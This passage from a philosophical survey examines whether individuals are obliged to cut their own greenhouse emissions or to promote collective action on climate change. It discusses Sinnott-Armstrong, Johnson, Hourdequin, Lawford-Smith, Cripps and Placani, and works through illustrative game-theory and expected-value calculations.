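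This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, and Johnson gave much the same one, but it does not settle whether the drive is wrong. Some things ought to be illegal because they are already wrong, as owning slaves was before abolition, while others, such as driving on the left in France, are wrong only because there is a rule against them. Sinnott-Armstrong needs the Sunday drive to be of the second kind. He can claim that only if the drive does no harm, so this reply also depends on his argument about causation.

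Johnson reasoned from the incentives of a commons, where others gain by taking what one herder leaves. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument requires only that a contribution be too small to matter, so it is a version of the no-difference objection. It suits the atmosphere better than Johnson's argument does, but it covers fewer cases. Among ten herders, each extra animal takes 1.8 from the other nine, so under the harm principle a herder should hold back even without an agreement, at least if she can afford to, whereas Johnson would have let her add the animal. A company that causes a tenth of the damage could not use Sinnott-Armstrong's argument either.

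Johnson also did more to defend the political duty. He derived it from a general duty to promote the common good, and he explained why organising could succeed where holding back would fail. Sinnott-Armstrong tested many principles to see whether any forbade the drive, but he did not test the duty to press governments in the same way, and in the bridge case he simply assumed it. He had argued that citizens do not inherit their government's obligations, so he needed to explain why they must still make the government meet those obligations.

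### The 2018 defence

In *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) called the drive "joyguzzling" and defended a more guarded claim. They argued that joyguzzling violates no moral requirement as long as the amount of greenhouse gas is reasonable. They allowed that it may be better or more virtuous to refrain, and that a law or a near-universal social norm could create a requirement to do so.

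Several critics had argued that each driver shares in the wrong that drivers do together. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong contrasted drivers with the senators who stabbed Julius Caesar. The senators conspired to kill him and each inflicted a separate wound, whereas drivers do not coordinate, intend any harm, or directly injure anyone.

The two philosophers also attacked an argument that works by division, as Glover's did for the stolen beans. Suppose that raising the concentration of carbon dioxide by 100 parts per million within a few decades causes a total amount of suffering *S*. One joyride raises the concentration by about one part in 10¹⁸. Since 100 parts per million is one part in 10⁴, the ride's share of the suffering would be

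*S* × 10⁻¹⁸ ÷ 10⁻⁴ = *S* ÷ 10¹⁴.

If *S* is vast, even a hundred-trillionth of it might be enough to make the ride wrong.

Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong replied that the harm of climate change is emergent, meaning that it belongs to the whole but not to its parts. Oil is yellow and slimy, but no molecule of it is even slightly yellow or slimy. Likewise, they argued, large groups of greenhouse gas molecules make the climate more dangerous, but the few from one car don't cause even a small part of the danger. They compared the drive to plucking one hair from a man's head, which makes no difference to whether he is bald.

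They had a second reply in case the first failed. Even if the climate has thresholds and a single drive could cross one, the world emits constantly, so without that drive someone else's emissions would cross it a fraction of a second later. The philosopher Mark Budolfson, who rejects Sinnott-Armstrong's overall view, has made the same point about timing. He also defends the principle that nobody has to do something she knows to be both burdensome and futile. As stated, this principle does little to help the Sunday driver, since staying home would hardly be a burden.

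### Drops, overkill and emergence

Skjerve and Lavik answered by distinguishing cases that people tend to lump together in this debate. In a drop-in-the-ocean case, one act has a real but very small effect. In an overkill case, the outcome will happen whatever the person does. In an emergence case, the act does no harm by itself but belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

If the drive does a tiny amount of harm, Skjerve and Lavik think it is clearly wrong, just as it is wrong to pinch someone's finger for no reason, even though the pain lasts only a second. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong had objected that if every tiny harm counted, people would have to give up cooked food and warm water. Skjerve and Lavik reply that a small harm is a reason against an act, but a good enough reason can outweigh it. In their view, the reasons for cooking easily outweigh the harm, while the reasons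 for a ride for fun do not, because it has many cleaner substitutes.

Skjerve and Lavik's example of overkill is an airline passenger who keeps eating peanuts while a doctor struggles to save a man with a severe nut allergy. The passenger has every reason to think the damage is already done. Skjerve and Lavik leave open whether the passenger has a duty to stop, because they deny that emissions are like this. Nobody knows that the climate has passed a point of no return or that politics is bound to fail.

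This also weakens the argument about timing, which works if emissions will rise past every threshold regardless. If the world eventually stops adding to the total, each ride makes the final total slightly higher, and the world might have avoided a threshold just below that total altogether.

Most of Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong's case therefore rests on emergence, which is too weak to support it. One molecule of oil is not slimy by itself, but their own test is what difference a marginal addition makes, and every driver adds exhaust to what is already in the air. Their comparison with baldness does concern one more or one fewer, but it depends on the vagueness of the word "bald", and much of the damage from climate change is not vague in that way. Suppose a sea wall gives way after a billion rides and would have held without them. If the rides were removed one at a time, at some point the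 wall would hold. One ride therefore made the difference, and no driver knows that it was not his.

Skjerve and Lavik therefore treat the drive as a threshold case, like skipping a child's measles vaccination when nobody knows how close the community is to losing herd immunity. One ride is very unlikely to make a difference, but the harm would be great if it did. Philosophers disagree about the estimates that determine whether the expected harm is large enough to matter.

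Some harms may have no exact threshold. Vance adapts a case of Parfit's in which a thousand torturers each turn a dial once. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but together they leave him in severe pain. Vance finds the argument from emergence compelling in such cases, but still thinks the torturers and the joyguzzlers act wrongly. So even if Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong are right that one ride does no harm, they also have to show that an act can be wrong only if it makes a difference.

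They must allow exceptions to this, because the sixth person pushing the car makes no difference either. They explain such exceptions by intention, unusualness, coordination and direct physical force. Skjerve and Lavik describe a case with none of these features. Two men want to buy every packet of Sudafed in a drugstore, and the pharmacist suspects that they are going from shop to shop collecting ingredients for methamphetamine. If he refuses, they will buy the packets down the road. Selling a common medicine is normal for a pharmacist, and he does not intend to help make drugs, but it still seems wrong to sell.

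Neither case matches the drive exactly. A defender of the drive can point out that the pharmacist helps particular people commit a crime, while the driver helps nobody do anything. The joggers who push Vance's car aren't helping a criminal, since nobody there intends a death, but they do push the victim with their own hands. Together, the cases still make it hard to believe that the driver is innocent merely because he lacks a bad intention or a guilty accomplice, or because his exhaust strikes nobody directly.

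The critics have the stronger arguments here, though they establish less than Skjerve and Lavik claim. Skjerve and Lavik point to a few cases in which people have duties, note the lack of a clear case in which they don't, and conclude too quickly that everyone in a relevantly similar position has a duty. Vance's limited principle, that it is wrong to contribute to a severe and foreseen harm when you would lose little by refraining, is safer. It covers the Sunday drive but not driving to work when there is no other way to get there, and it does not imply that cutting back matters more than politics.

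Skjerve and Lavik also distinguish two meanings of "obligation". A person may have sufficient moral reason to follow a norm, or the community may have sufficient reason to enforce it through praise, criticism and guilt. The second kind of obligation concerns the whole practice of joyguzzling, so the harmlessness of one ride would be irrelevant to it. They compare joyguzzling to corruption, which a country can hardly eliminate by law while its citizens see nothing wrong with bribes. The two sides are closer on this point than they appear, since Sinnott-Armstrong had already allowed that public condemnation of wasteful driving might be justified.

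In 2005 Sinnott-Armstrong held that people's real obligation was to press governments, but in their 2018 paper Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong wrote only that individuals "might" have requirements of this kind. They had reason to be cautious because, as Skjerve and Lavik point out, the arguments that excuse the driver would also excuse a citizen who never votes.

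## 2010 to 2016: whether private restraint helps win a collective agreement

Johnson and Sinnott-Armstrong both thought that a campaigner could keep driving while she worked to change the law. Marion Hourdequin objected in *Climate, Collective Action and Individual Ethical Obligations* (2010), published in *Environmental Values*. She accepted the duty to work for a political solution but argued that anyone who takes it seriously must also cut her own emissions. Johnson replied in 2011, and Hourdequin answered him in the same issue. They argued about whether private cuts help win a collective agreement, while the earlier debate had mostly been about whether such cuts help the climate.

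### Integrity

Hourdequin based her argument on integrity. In her account, a person of integrity makes certain commitments central to who she is and keeps her commitments consistent with one another. Someone committed to dealing with climate change will therefore act on that commitment at home as well as in politics, and will generally avoid frivolous emissions.

Hourdequin gave two reasons for valuing integrity. First, people find it unpleasant when their private lives clash with their politics. Second, integrity shows others that a commitment is genuine. A politician who supports environmental laws but lives lavishly, for example, invites doubts about his sincerity. Hourdequin added that people who see themselves as bound to others, rather than as making choices in isolation, influence other people by example.

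Sinnott-Armstrong had argued that a driver who campaigns against gas guzzlers is consistent as long as the law he wants would bind him too. Hourdequin's standard is stricter, because it also requires his concern for the climate to affect how he lives. Trevor Hedberg's *Climate Change, Moral Integrity, and Obligations to Reduce Individual Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2018) defends a version of her argument. Hedberg illustrates the failing with a plantation owner who calls for the abolition of slavery while keeping his own slaves, and a political leader who works to end hunger but never gives to charity. Neither is much like the driver, since the owner and the leader could each plainly do some good by acting alone.

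In Hedberg's version, people have a duty to work for a political solution and ought to live with integrity, so they also have a duty to cut their own emissions, unless they are already doing all that anyone could reasonably expect of them. The exception covers an activist who puts all her energy into politics. Hedberg also allows Al Gore to fly around the country giving talks about climate change, because the talks may lead to cuts much larger than the emissions from his flights.

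Hedberg recognises that the step from politics to private life is difficult. A person who does not believe in God can be committed to solving climate change without praying for a solution, because she does not think prayer would help. Similarly, he writes, if private emissions cuts did nothing for political action, it would be hard to explain why refusing to make them shows a lack of integrity. He argues that they do help, by making campaigners more credible and by modelling the way of life that a solution will eventually require.

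So the appeal to integrity does not answer the no-difference objection, which now applies to a cut's effect on politics instead of on the atmosphere. The argument is also close to Johnson's 2003 point about credibility. Since the example of prayer depends on what the person believes, a campaigner who sincerely thinks that private cuts are useless may be wrong about the facts, but she is not a hypocrite.

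Hedberg discusses a case in which integrity seems to matter even when an act is futile. An old woman in Nazi Germany speaks out against the persecution of the Jews, although her neighbours think her a silly eccentric and she cannot hope to change anything. Hedberg admires her and thinks integrity explains why. But he denies that she has a duty to protest if protesting cannot possibly help.

The appeal to integrity is also vague about how much to cut. People have other commitments, and Hedberg thinks that love of family can justify flying home for the holidays, though perhaps twice a year instead of three or four times. He proposes that whatever a person is doing now, she should try to do a little more, until further cuts would compromise her other values. He clearly rules out only emissions that serve nothing she cares about. That may not rule out the Sunday drive, since he lets a love of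 film count against cutting back and a driver could claim to love driving. Hedberg replies that someone who always puts her other values first is not really committed to the climate. This rules out never cutting back, but it does not specify how much to cut.

### Johnson's concession

In *The Possibility of a Joint Communiqué*, Johnson agreed with Hourdequin that people have an obligation to reduce their emissions. Johnson kept most of his 2003 position, although this concession looks like a retraction and Hedberg calls it one. Johnson still denied that people must cut their emissions to the level that would be sustainable if everyone did the same. He required only limited cuts that serve the primary duty to organise.

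Suppose the sustainable level is two tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and a campaigner emits fifteen. The Kantian view that Johnson rejected would require her to cut thirteen tonnes whatever anyone else does. On Johnson's view, how much she should cut depends on what helps her to organise. If her neighbours will take her seriously once she has sold her second car and reduced her emissions to eleven tonnes, she can stop there and put the rest of her effort into the campaign. Cuts that nobody knows about would matter only if they helped in some other way, such as by keeping up her morale.

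Johnson agreed on the condition that Hourdequin recognise a fundamental difference between the duty to avoid acts that are harmful by themselves and people's duties in a tragedy of the commons. The distinction matters because people normally have to fulfil a duty not to harm in full. A poisoner, for example, does not fulfil it by reducing the dose, even if the reduction impresses others. If a frivolous drive does harm by itself, as some of Sinnott-Armstrong's critics think, limited cuts chosen for their political effect are not enough.

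### Restraint as a message

Hourdequin (2011), in *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility*, wrote that she and Johnson now differed over how effectively personal cuts spur broader change. She argued that such cuts can communicate something to other people and can make a collective action problem easier to solve by changing its structure. These problems are much harder when people behave as traditional game theory assumes than when they are inclined to cooperate and trust others to do the same. Hourdequin concluded that people need moral norms favouring restraint and ought to follow them.

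Johnson argued in 2003 that a herder who reduces her herd tells the others only that there are fewer animals on the grass. A simple game shows when that information would matter. Suppose two herders share a pasture, and each can either limit her grazing or overgraze. The payoffs are symmetric, and one herder's are as follows:

| | Neighbour restrains | Neighbour overuses |
|---|---|---|
| She restrains | 3 | 0 |
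| She overuses | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that her neighbour restrains. The expected value of restraint is 3*p*, and the expected value of overuse is 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better when

3*p* > 1 + *p*, that is, when *p* > ½.

This is an assurance game. Each herder does best by restraining if she is sure enough that the other will too. It can still end badly. If each expects the other to overuse the grass, both will overuse it, since 1 is better than 0.

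In this game, restraint can work as a message. Suppose the neighbour thinks she has a 40% chance of holding back. Restraint is then worth 1.2 to him and overuse 1.4, so he overuses. If he sees her smaller herd and raises his estimate to 60%, restraint is worth 1.8 and overuse 1.6, so he holds back too.

Suppose instead that a herder who overuses the grass while the other restrains gets 4 rather than 2. The expected value of overuse becomes 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is always 1 more than the 3*p* from restraint. She therefore does better by overusing the grass, however sure she is that the other will hold back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the ten herders on Hardin's pasture are in one. If she keeps a smaller herd in this case, her neighbour learns only that he can get 4 by taking advantage of her.

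Hourdequin's claim about structure can be read as saying that restraint, or a norm that favours it, can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Call the lone overuser's payoff *T*. As long as *T* is below 3, restraint pays when

*p* > 1 ÷ (4 − *T*).

Suppose a norm makes the neighbour ashamed to exploit someone who is holding back. If the shame is as bad for him as losing 2, it reduces *T* from 4 to 2, and he will restrain himself once he is more than 50% sure that she will too. If it is only as bad as losing 1.2, *T* is 2.8 and he has to be more than 83% sure. If it is as bad as losing 1 or less, it does not change his choice, because *T* is still at least 3.

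Such a norm would partly serve the purpose that Johnson gave to penalties. He could hardly object in principle, since he also said that real people have scruples and care what their neighbours think. But Hourdequin's argument shows mainly that it would be good if most people followed such a norm. To show that one person should follow it before most others do, she needs to show that one person's example helps it spread. Otherwise the no-difference objection applies to the norm as well.

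### Signals that are hard to fake

A herder who wants her neighbour to know that she will hold back could tell him, and Johnson thought the ability to talk was the organiser's great advantage. But the neighbour has a reason to doubt her. In both games she gains if he holds back, whatever she plans to do herself, so she has a reason to promise restraint even if she does not mean it.

Holly Lawford-Smith (2015), in *Unethical Consumption & Obligations to Signal*, used this problem to argue for a duty. She wrote mainly about goods such as sweatshop clothing but counted climate change as a problem of the same kind. She denied that every such purchase violates somebody's rights, so she did not think there was a straightforward duty not to buy. But she argued that people could stop these harms if they organised, and that many who would join in do nothing because they think nobody else is willing.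 In her view, each person should at least avoid giving others a reason to think so, and can do that by signalling that they will cooperate if enough others do.

Lawford-Smith worried that some signals are too easy to send to be believed. She imagined meeting a woman whose T-shirt announces that she will offset all her emissions if other people will too. The shirt is less impressive if activists around the corner are giving them away. Lawford-Smith drew on Robert Frank's argument that a reliable signal must be difficult or costly, and concluded that the best one might be to buy ethical products publicly and avoid the others. Choosing a vegan café for lunch is good evidence of commitment only in a city that has few of them.

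Her argument also answers the complaint that a boycott is too much to ask for the sake of its tiny direct effect. It may be reasonable to ask as a step towards a group that could do far more. But the argument applies only to restraint that other people can see, and Lawford-Smith accepted that environmentalists who eat vegan food at home and meat in restaurants would do better to switch the two. Lawford-Smith (2016), in *Climate Matters Pro Tanto, Does It Matter All-Things-Considered?*, also argued that ordinary life involves people in more injustices than they can reasonably avoid, so they may have to choose which to avoid. Presumably they may also have to choose which causes to signal about.

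A signal can require sacrifice and still be unreliable. In the assurance game, a sincere herder who persuades her neighbour to restrain himself gets 3 instead of 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, a herder who tricks her neighbour into restraint gets 4 instead of 1, so she would be willing to give up more than the sincere herder to send a convincing signal. But she cannot fake continued restraint, because she is not exploiting anybody as long as she keeps her herd small. This is a better argument for real cuts than the sacrifice they require.

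Lawford-Smith also claimed that the effects of signalling grow exponentially, because each person influenced goes on to influence others. That is true only if each signaller wins over more than one new person on average, a number Lawford-Smith did not estimate. If the average, *r*, is below one, the whole chain, including the person who started it, comes to 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) people. The first person therefore adds one other person to the cause if *r* is 0.5, and nine if it is 0.9.

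### From private habits to public policy

Lawford-Smith (2016), in *Difference-Making and Individuals' Climate-Related Obligations*, linked private emissions cuts more directly to regulation. New governments often repeal what the last one introduced, so she thought lasting change usually has to come from below, though she allowed that this may vary by place. People who recognise a duty to reduce their own emissions will support a suitable policy when it is proposed, or push for one, and their new habits show the people around them what they value. On this view, a person who has given up her car signals that she would accept a rule against driving.

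That is plausible, but people can cut back without wanting a law, or can feel that they have done their share by cutting back. Lawford-Smith herself cited an American survey in which many people who thought climate change was serious had changed their behaviour, but only a tiny proportion of them had gone on to take civic action. Hedberg reports similar findings from surveys in the early 2010s, in which only about 10% of Americans had contacted a politician about climate change in the past year, and about a quarter of those had not asked for action.

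Private duties were more popular, at least in principle. In a 2010 survey, 76% of Americans said it was important to walk or cycle instead of driving. Hedberg therefore proposes reversing the argument from integrity for the general public. If people already think they should avoid unnecessary emissions, integrity requires them to work for a political solution too. He expects this version to persuade more people, and he considers political action more important than private restraint.

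The same survey gives a reason to doubt that it would. Only 15% of the people who thought walking or cycling was important did it often or always. People who can tolerate that gap between their values and their travel can probably also tolerate one between their shopping and their politics. These surveys also can't show whether private cuts lead people towards political action or away from it, which researchers later tested in experiments.

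By 2011, Johnson and Hourdequin agreed that people must work for a collective solution and must also make some cuts of their own. They still disagreed about how much one person's visible restraint leads others to restrain themselves or accept a common rule. If the effect is large, a campaigner should cut back well beyond what she needs for credibility, but if it is small, she should spend the effort on organising instead. And if people treat private cuts as a substitute for politics, as Johnson feared, encouraging such cuts could make an agreement less likely.

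## 2013 to 2020: Elizabeth Cripps on the duty to promote collective action

Johnson, Sinnott-Armstrong and Hourdequin all held that people should work for a collective agreement, but none explained why in much detail. Johnson appealed to a general duty to promote the common good, and Sinnott-Armstrong assumed that citizens must press their governments. Elizabeth Cripps, a political theorist at the University of Edinburgh, justified the duty much more fully in *Climate Change and the Moral Agent* (2013).

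Cripps started from the puzzle of who has the duty to stop climate change. Nobody causes it alone, and the people who cause it together are not an organisation that decided to do so. A government can have a duty to repair a dangerous bridge because the government already exists and can act. The world has no such body, so it may seem that nobody has the duty to stop climate change.

Cripps argues that the people concerned have a weakly collective duty, meaning a duty to organise themselves as needed to prevent a harm, even though they are not yet an organised group. In her conference paper *Climate Change, Collective Responsibility and Individual Duties*, she imagines a crowd of holidaymakers who see a child drowning. The rescue would take most of them acting together, and nobody has organised them. Each could say she has no duty to save the child, because she can't do it alone and nobody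 has a duty to do the impossible.

Cripps (2017), in *Do parents have a special duty to mitigate climate change?*, answered this kind of excuse with another case. Several fathers and their children are stranded for years in a place without schools. No father knows enough to educate his child alone, but together they could teach all the children. A father who has not tried to get the others to cooperate cannot plead that educating his child is impossible, and a holidaymaker who has not called out to the people around her cannot make that kind of excuse either.

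This removes an excuse without creating a duty. The fathers already owe their children an education, but people who emit greenhouse gases need some reason to think they owe anybody a solution to climate change. Cripps offered four such reasons.

### Four grounds for the duty

In a summary of the book for a University of Edinburgh blog, Cripps began with shared self-interest. She argued that younger people would all be fundamentally better off if the world limited climate change, but none of them can limit it alone, so they owe it to one another to act. The ten herders are in the same position, since each stands to lose 1 if they reach no agreement. But this argument gives old people less reason to act, and some rich people may be able to pay to avoid the danger. In her paper on parents, Cripps accepted that some very rich parents could protect their own children without collective action,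 for instance by paying for them to avoid the worst-hit areas.

The usual principle of beneficence requires a person to prevent serious suffering if she can do so without significant sacrifice. Like several earlier philosophers, Cripps extended this duty to people who could form a group capable of preventing the suffering but have not yet done so. It therefore applies to affluent people everywhere, including any who emit very little. Johnson's duty to promote the common good was similar, but Cripps's principle has a more definite aim and a limit on sacrifice. She later explained that the limit covers both stages of a shared duty. Nobody has to make unreasonable sacrifices to get the others to cooperate, and the duty exists only if some possible scheme would not demand such sacrifices from any participant.

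The next ground is responsibility for harm. Most people accept that they must not do serious, foreseeable harm to others. Cripps had defended a collective version of this principle in *Climate Change, Collective Harm and Legitimate Coercion* (2011), partly to show how a liberal who wants the state to interfere as little as possible could accept strong measures on climate change. On her view, people can be collectively responsible for harm that predictably results from their separate acts, even if they never intended to do anything together. The philosopher Adriana Placani (2024), in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, lists three conditions that Cripps considers sufficient:

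1. The people's acts together caused harm, and they foresaw this or could reasonably be expected to have foreseen it.
2. They knew, or should have known, that enough others were in a similar position for their combined acts to cause the harm.
3. They could have avoided their contributions without a sacrifice comparable to the harm.

Cripps places people in the group of polluters if they emit more than the sustainable level and could avoid the excess without losing a fundamental interest. Kantians proposed that level as a limit on what each person may emit, but Cripps used it to identify the people who must help to organise collective action. Like Kahn's duty to take precautions, this explains why polluters owe more than bystanders.

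The last ground for the duty is what moral agents owe themselves. In *Justice, integrity and moral community*, Cripps (2017) described people as seeing the world from the perspective of their own interests and projects, from that of their relationships, and from an impersonal moral perspective in which anybody's severe suffering matters. Without collective action, someone who takes climate change seriously is constantly torn between these perspectives. She can give up things central to her life or her family's, or live with having done little about a very great harm. Cripps called these marring choices. Since people could avoid them by acting together, she thought they owed it to themselves to do so.

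This is an attractive account of why committed people would welcome an agreement, but it gives someone who feels no such conflict little reason to want one. Cripps was wary of telling contented SUV drivers that they were acting against their own interests. Her later papers rely mainly on beneficence and responsibility for harm. Either could support a duty to organise, but they may support different duties in the meantime. Someone who sees herself as a potential rescuer will ask how she can help most, but if she sees herself as one of the polluters, she may first ask how to stop polluting.

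### Promotional, mimicking and direct duties

Cripps distinguished three kinds of duty that a person might have while others fail to act. A promotional duty is a duty to help bring about collective action, for example by campaigning for a carbon tax. A mimicking duty is a duty to do what a fair collective scheme would require if one existed, such as cutting one's emissions to the share that a fair treaty would allow. A direct duty is a duty to help the victims or reduce the harm oneself or with a few others, as when a few friends pay for a village's flood defences.

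The conference paper describes a case in which all three are possible. Hundreds of people are crowding onto a bridge that can hold only fifty, and children are swimming underneath. Someone on the bridge could try to organise the crowd, step off as a fair plan would probably have required, or run down and get the children out of the water.

Cripps put promoting collective action first, with direct duties as a supplement, for reasons of effectiveness, efficiency and fairness. In an example that Placani discusses, a dam has broken above a populated area and the water is killing more and more people. The bystanders could each rescue individual victims, or they could act together to repair the dam and rescue those already in the water. Acting together is more effective because it stops the flood and so prevents further deaths. It also wastes less effort and can divide the work fairly instead of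 leaving it to the most conscientious. Cripps held that people owe effectiveness to the victims, and fairness and efficiency to the others who share the duty.

But the example shows only that a joint repair would be better than separate rescues. A bystander has to choose between a rescue and an attempt to organise a repair, which may fail. Suppose there are twenty bystanders, each of whom could save two people alone, and a joint repair would save two hundred. If one of them spends her time organising and has a probability *p* of success, the expected number saved is

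200*p* + 38(1 − *p*),

compared with 40 if everyone sticks to separate rescues. Organising is better if *p* is above 1 in 81, or about 1.2%. That is a low bar, but someone whom nobody will listen to may not reach it, and then she should start pulling people out. So promotion comes first only where it has a reasonable chance of success.

Cripps saw the appeal of mimicking, since it seems unfair to ask more of anyone than she would have to do if everyone else cooperated. The philosopher Liam Murphy turned this thought into a general limit on such duties. But a limit on how much a person must do does not determine what she must do. She could spend the same time and money on a campaign as she would have spent on her fair share of emissions cuts. Cripps also rejected the limit itself. She drew on Anja Karnein's argument that others' failure to act can change what a person has to do without changing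 how much sacrifice is too much. Below that level of sacrifice, a person may have to do more because others do less.

Cripps (2020), in *Individual climate justice duties*, also explained why concern for good results does not favour mimicking. A rule consequentialist, who judges acts by the rules that would have the best results if people followed them, might tell each person to do her part in the ideal plan. But many people will not do their parts, and she would do more good by persuading some of them or making up for what they leave undone. Even a plan restricted to willing participants could go wrong if they misjudge what the others are doing or favour local projects. Some measures also have no part that a person can perform alone. She can reduce her emissions without a treaty, but she cannot pay her share into a global fund for flood defences that nobody has set up.

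Cripps also considered Kantian and virtue-based arguments for mimicking, and concluded that none shows that mimicking is the first thing morality requires. The philosopher Dale Jamieson had suggested that people who care about results would do better to think in terms of green virtues, because this would motivate them to change their habits. Cripps recommended nearly the opposite, that people moved by collective harm or by beneficence should think about what would work.

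### The cooperative promotional model

A duty to promote collective action is vague. People can vote, march, write to politicians, become vegans or invest in solar power, and nobody can do everything. In 2020 Cripps proposed the cooperative promotional model to help them choose. Under this model, a person must act with other motivated people, as far as she can without unreasonable sacrifice, to promote fair, efficient and effective global progress on both mitigation (limiting climate change) and adaptation (protecting people from its effects). Actions that would earlier have counted as mimicking or direct now fall under this duty if they promote such progress.

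People can act together without a formal organisation. Several climbers who come across stranded tourists could help them as a mountain rescue team with a leader, as strangers who talk over what to do, or as strangers who each go to the nearest tourist. The motivated people of the whole world cannot currently act as one group, so a person has to work through smaller groups, such as a charity or the vegan movement.

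To explain how she should choose among them, Cripps imagined fifty people stuck on a small island the day before a dangerous storm. Twenty people on the mainland all want to help. They can prepare one big boat, which is the most likely to succeed but cannot sail in certain unlikely weather. Or they can prepare several small boats, which are riskier but are the only option if that weather comes. Each person on the mainland goes through four steps:

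1. She works out how the groups could best divide the work. If there are enough people and materials, one team should prepare the big boat and another the small ones. If there are not, two rival teams could ruin both plans.
2. She works out where she fits in, given her skills and influence, the sacrifices involved, and what each team needs. A trained engineer might repair the big boat, while someone who gets severely seasick should probably not join a crew.
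3. She adjusts for other people's likely mistakes. If she is best suited to the big boat but sees nearly everyone heading for it, she should get ready to crew a small one.
4. She changes course when the facts change. If the weather settles for long enough to use the big boat, she leaves the small boats and helps to launch it.

Whether the rescuers should prepare small boats as a backup depends on how much dividing the workers would reduce the big boat's chance of success. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of weather that rules out the big boat. In other weather the big boat has a 90% chance of success, and the small boats have a 50% chance in any weather. If the rescuers prepare only the big boat, their chance of success is 0.9 × 90%, or 81%. Having the small boats in reserve raises it to 86%. But if dividing the workers lowers the big boat's chance in good weather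 from 90% to 80%, the total falls to 77%, and all twenty should work on the big boat. Climate campaigners face the same choice when they decide whether to support several technologies or concentrate on one.

The model makes Johnson's imperfect duty more definite. It gives a campaigner a way to decide how to spend her evenings, and under it she should look for work that other campaigners are neglecting, but it does not fix how many evenings she must give up. Cripps thought a person's contribution could matter either because of its expected value or, as the philosopher Julia Nefsky argues, because people can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it.

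### Cutting emissions as a means of promotion

In 2013 Cripps already thought, like Johnson, that a campaigner might need to cut their own emissions to be credible. In the 2020 model, personal cuts can also help a movement grow. As more people eat vegan food, for example, companies offer more of it, which makes it easier for others to change their diets. If enough people coordinate their cuts, they can also reduce climate change directly.

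These purposes may require different cuts. Lawford-Smith had argued that people must make a sacrifice to signal convincingly that they would accept new laws. But others are more likely to copy a change that looks easy and enjoyable. Cripps cited a study of advertisements for edible insects, in which taste and trendiness persuaded people more than environmental or health benefits did. So a campaigner who wants to show that she would accept expensive petrol should perhaps make a visible sacrifice, while one who wants her friends to travel by train should tell them how pleasant the journey was. Cripps expected her model to require the pleasant kind of change more often, because a sacrifice may be too much to ask of some people.

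In an Oxford talk under the same title, Cripps said that fulfilling the duty would almost certainly involve cutting one's own carbon footprint. Her position is close to Johnson's after his exchange with Hourdequin. On both views, how much a person should cut depends mainly on how the cut affects the collective effort.

### How much sacrifice is too much

The words "at reasonable cost" refer to a demandingness limit, the point beyond which a sacrifice is too great to be morally required. Cripps provisionally set this limit at serious interference, even temporary, with a central human interest. On this view, nobody has to accept a debilitating illness, a broken leg, or a separation of even a few weeks from their young children. Other duties, such as caring for a severely disabled partner, may also restrict what a person can do for the climate. In her summary of the 2013 book, Cripps wrote that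 it would not be wrong for her to refuse to abandon her family for the cause, but that people might reasonably blame her for refusing to give up her cappuccinos.

This limit still allows very large demands. Giving up one evening to attend a meeting doesn't interfere with any central interest, and neither does giving up the next. But a person who attended every meeting might eventually lose her friends. The limit therefore has to apply to everything she gives up over the years, and it is hard to say when the total becomes too much.

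Cripps assumed a limit on how much people must sacrifice but did not settle where it lies. If climate duties are duties not to harm, people may have to sacrifice much more, since the usual rule against serious harm allows few exceptions. She thought this was open to dispute, because an individual polluter has much less control over the harm than an organised group has over what it does. She also wondered whether the climate emergency might justify sacrifices like those countries ask for in wartime. Her model does not depend on where the limit lies, because people need a way to choose what to do whether it is high or low.

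### Three challenges and an amended duty

Cripps raised three challenges to her own model, one of which is how much it requires people to know. They must estimate each group's chances, how the groups' projects fit together and what other people will do, and they might reach the limit of reasonable sacrifice before finishing this research. Cripps replied that people can approximate and divide the work. Some could set up groups to compare different approaches, much as effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their resources, compare charities. Others could rely on existing organisations to check how their efforts fit together.

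Another challenge is that motivated people disagree. The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds, a large British charity, supports action on climate change but opposes most tidal barrages and lagoons, and some wind farms, because they damage wildlife. If groups like this refuse to compromise, they may block each other's projects and slow progress for everyone.

The hardest challenge comes from people who are not motivated at all. Motivated people can make up for them for a while, but excusing them permanently would be unfair and probably ineffective, since many of those who refuse to help are large emitters. So a campaigner has to persuade them or support rules that bind them. She will almost certainly fail with some of them, and the outcome then cannot be fully fair, efficient and effective.

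Cripps therefore amended the duty. A person should promote the most effective progress she can, and make it as fair and efficient as feasible. Suppose a rich country will join a treaty only if it can make just half the cuts it fairly owes, and other countries can make the rest. If the talks would otherwise collapse, then under the amended duty campaigners should accept the deal. Cripps gave effectiveness priority because the victims' basic interests matter more than dividing the work fairly among those who ought to protect them.

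Cripps was less sure how much a campaigner's own values should count, for example whether a bird lover must promote a tidal lagoon that would be the most efficient source of clean power. She was inclined to say that he may work on something else, such as adaptation aid, but must not campaign against the lagoon if this would slow progress. This compromise seems sensible, but it is hard to apply while people disagree about what will work. The bird lover may sincerely believe that lagoons are a waste of money, and keeping several options open while the evidence is unclear is part of the model.

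### Placani's objection

Placani accepts that polluters are collectively responsible for the harm of climate change, and argues that each of them therefore has a primary duty to cut her own emissions. The group of polluters is only a collection of people, with no leaders, shared aims or means of making decisions, so it cannot have a duty separate from theirs. If they do harm together, each has to stop contributing. Placani thinks Cripps makes polluters look as though they had merely come across harm that somebody else was doing.

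In Placani's example, ten strangers on an underground train each hold a strap. Unknown to them, the straps pull on a rope around an innocent person's neck. Each adds too little force for anyone to notice, but together they are strangling the victim. Then the passengers see what is happening reflected in a window. Placani says they should let go if they can, and that the same would be true if there were a billion of them. She also changes the broken dam case so that the bystanders are pulling pieces out of the dam themselves, in which case their first duty is surely to stop.

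Placani holds that people must give up emissions they do not need for a decent life, and must cut more as clean alternatives become cheaper. She allows that they may also have to vote or campaign, but considers the duty not to harm more stringent. On Cripps's definition, a polluter leaves the group only by cutting her emissions to the sustainable level, or as close to it as she can without losing a fundamental interest. The Kantian duty that Johnson rejected would require almost the same cuts.

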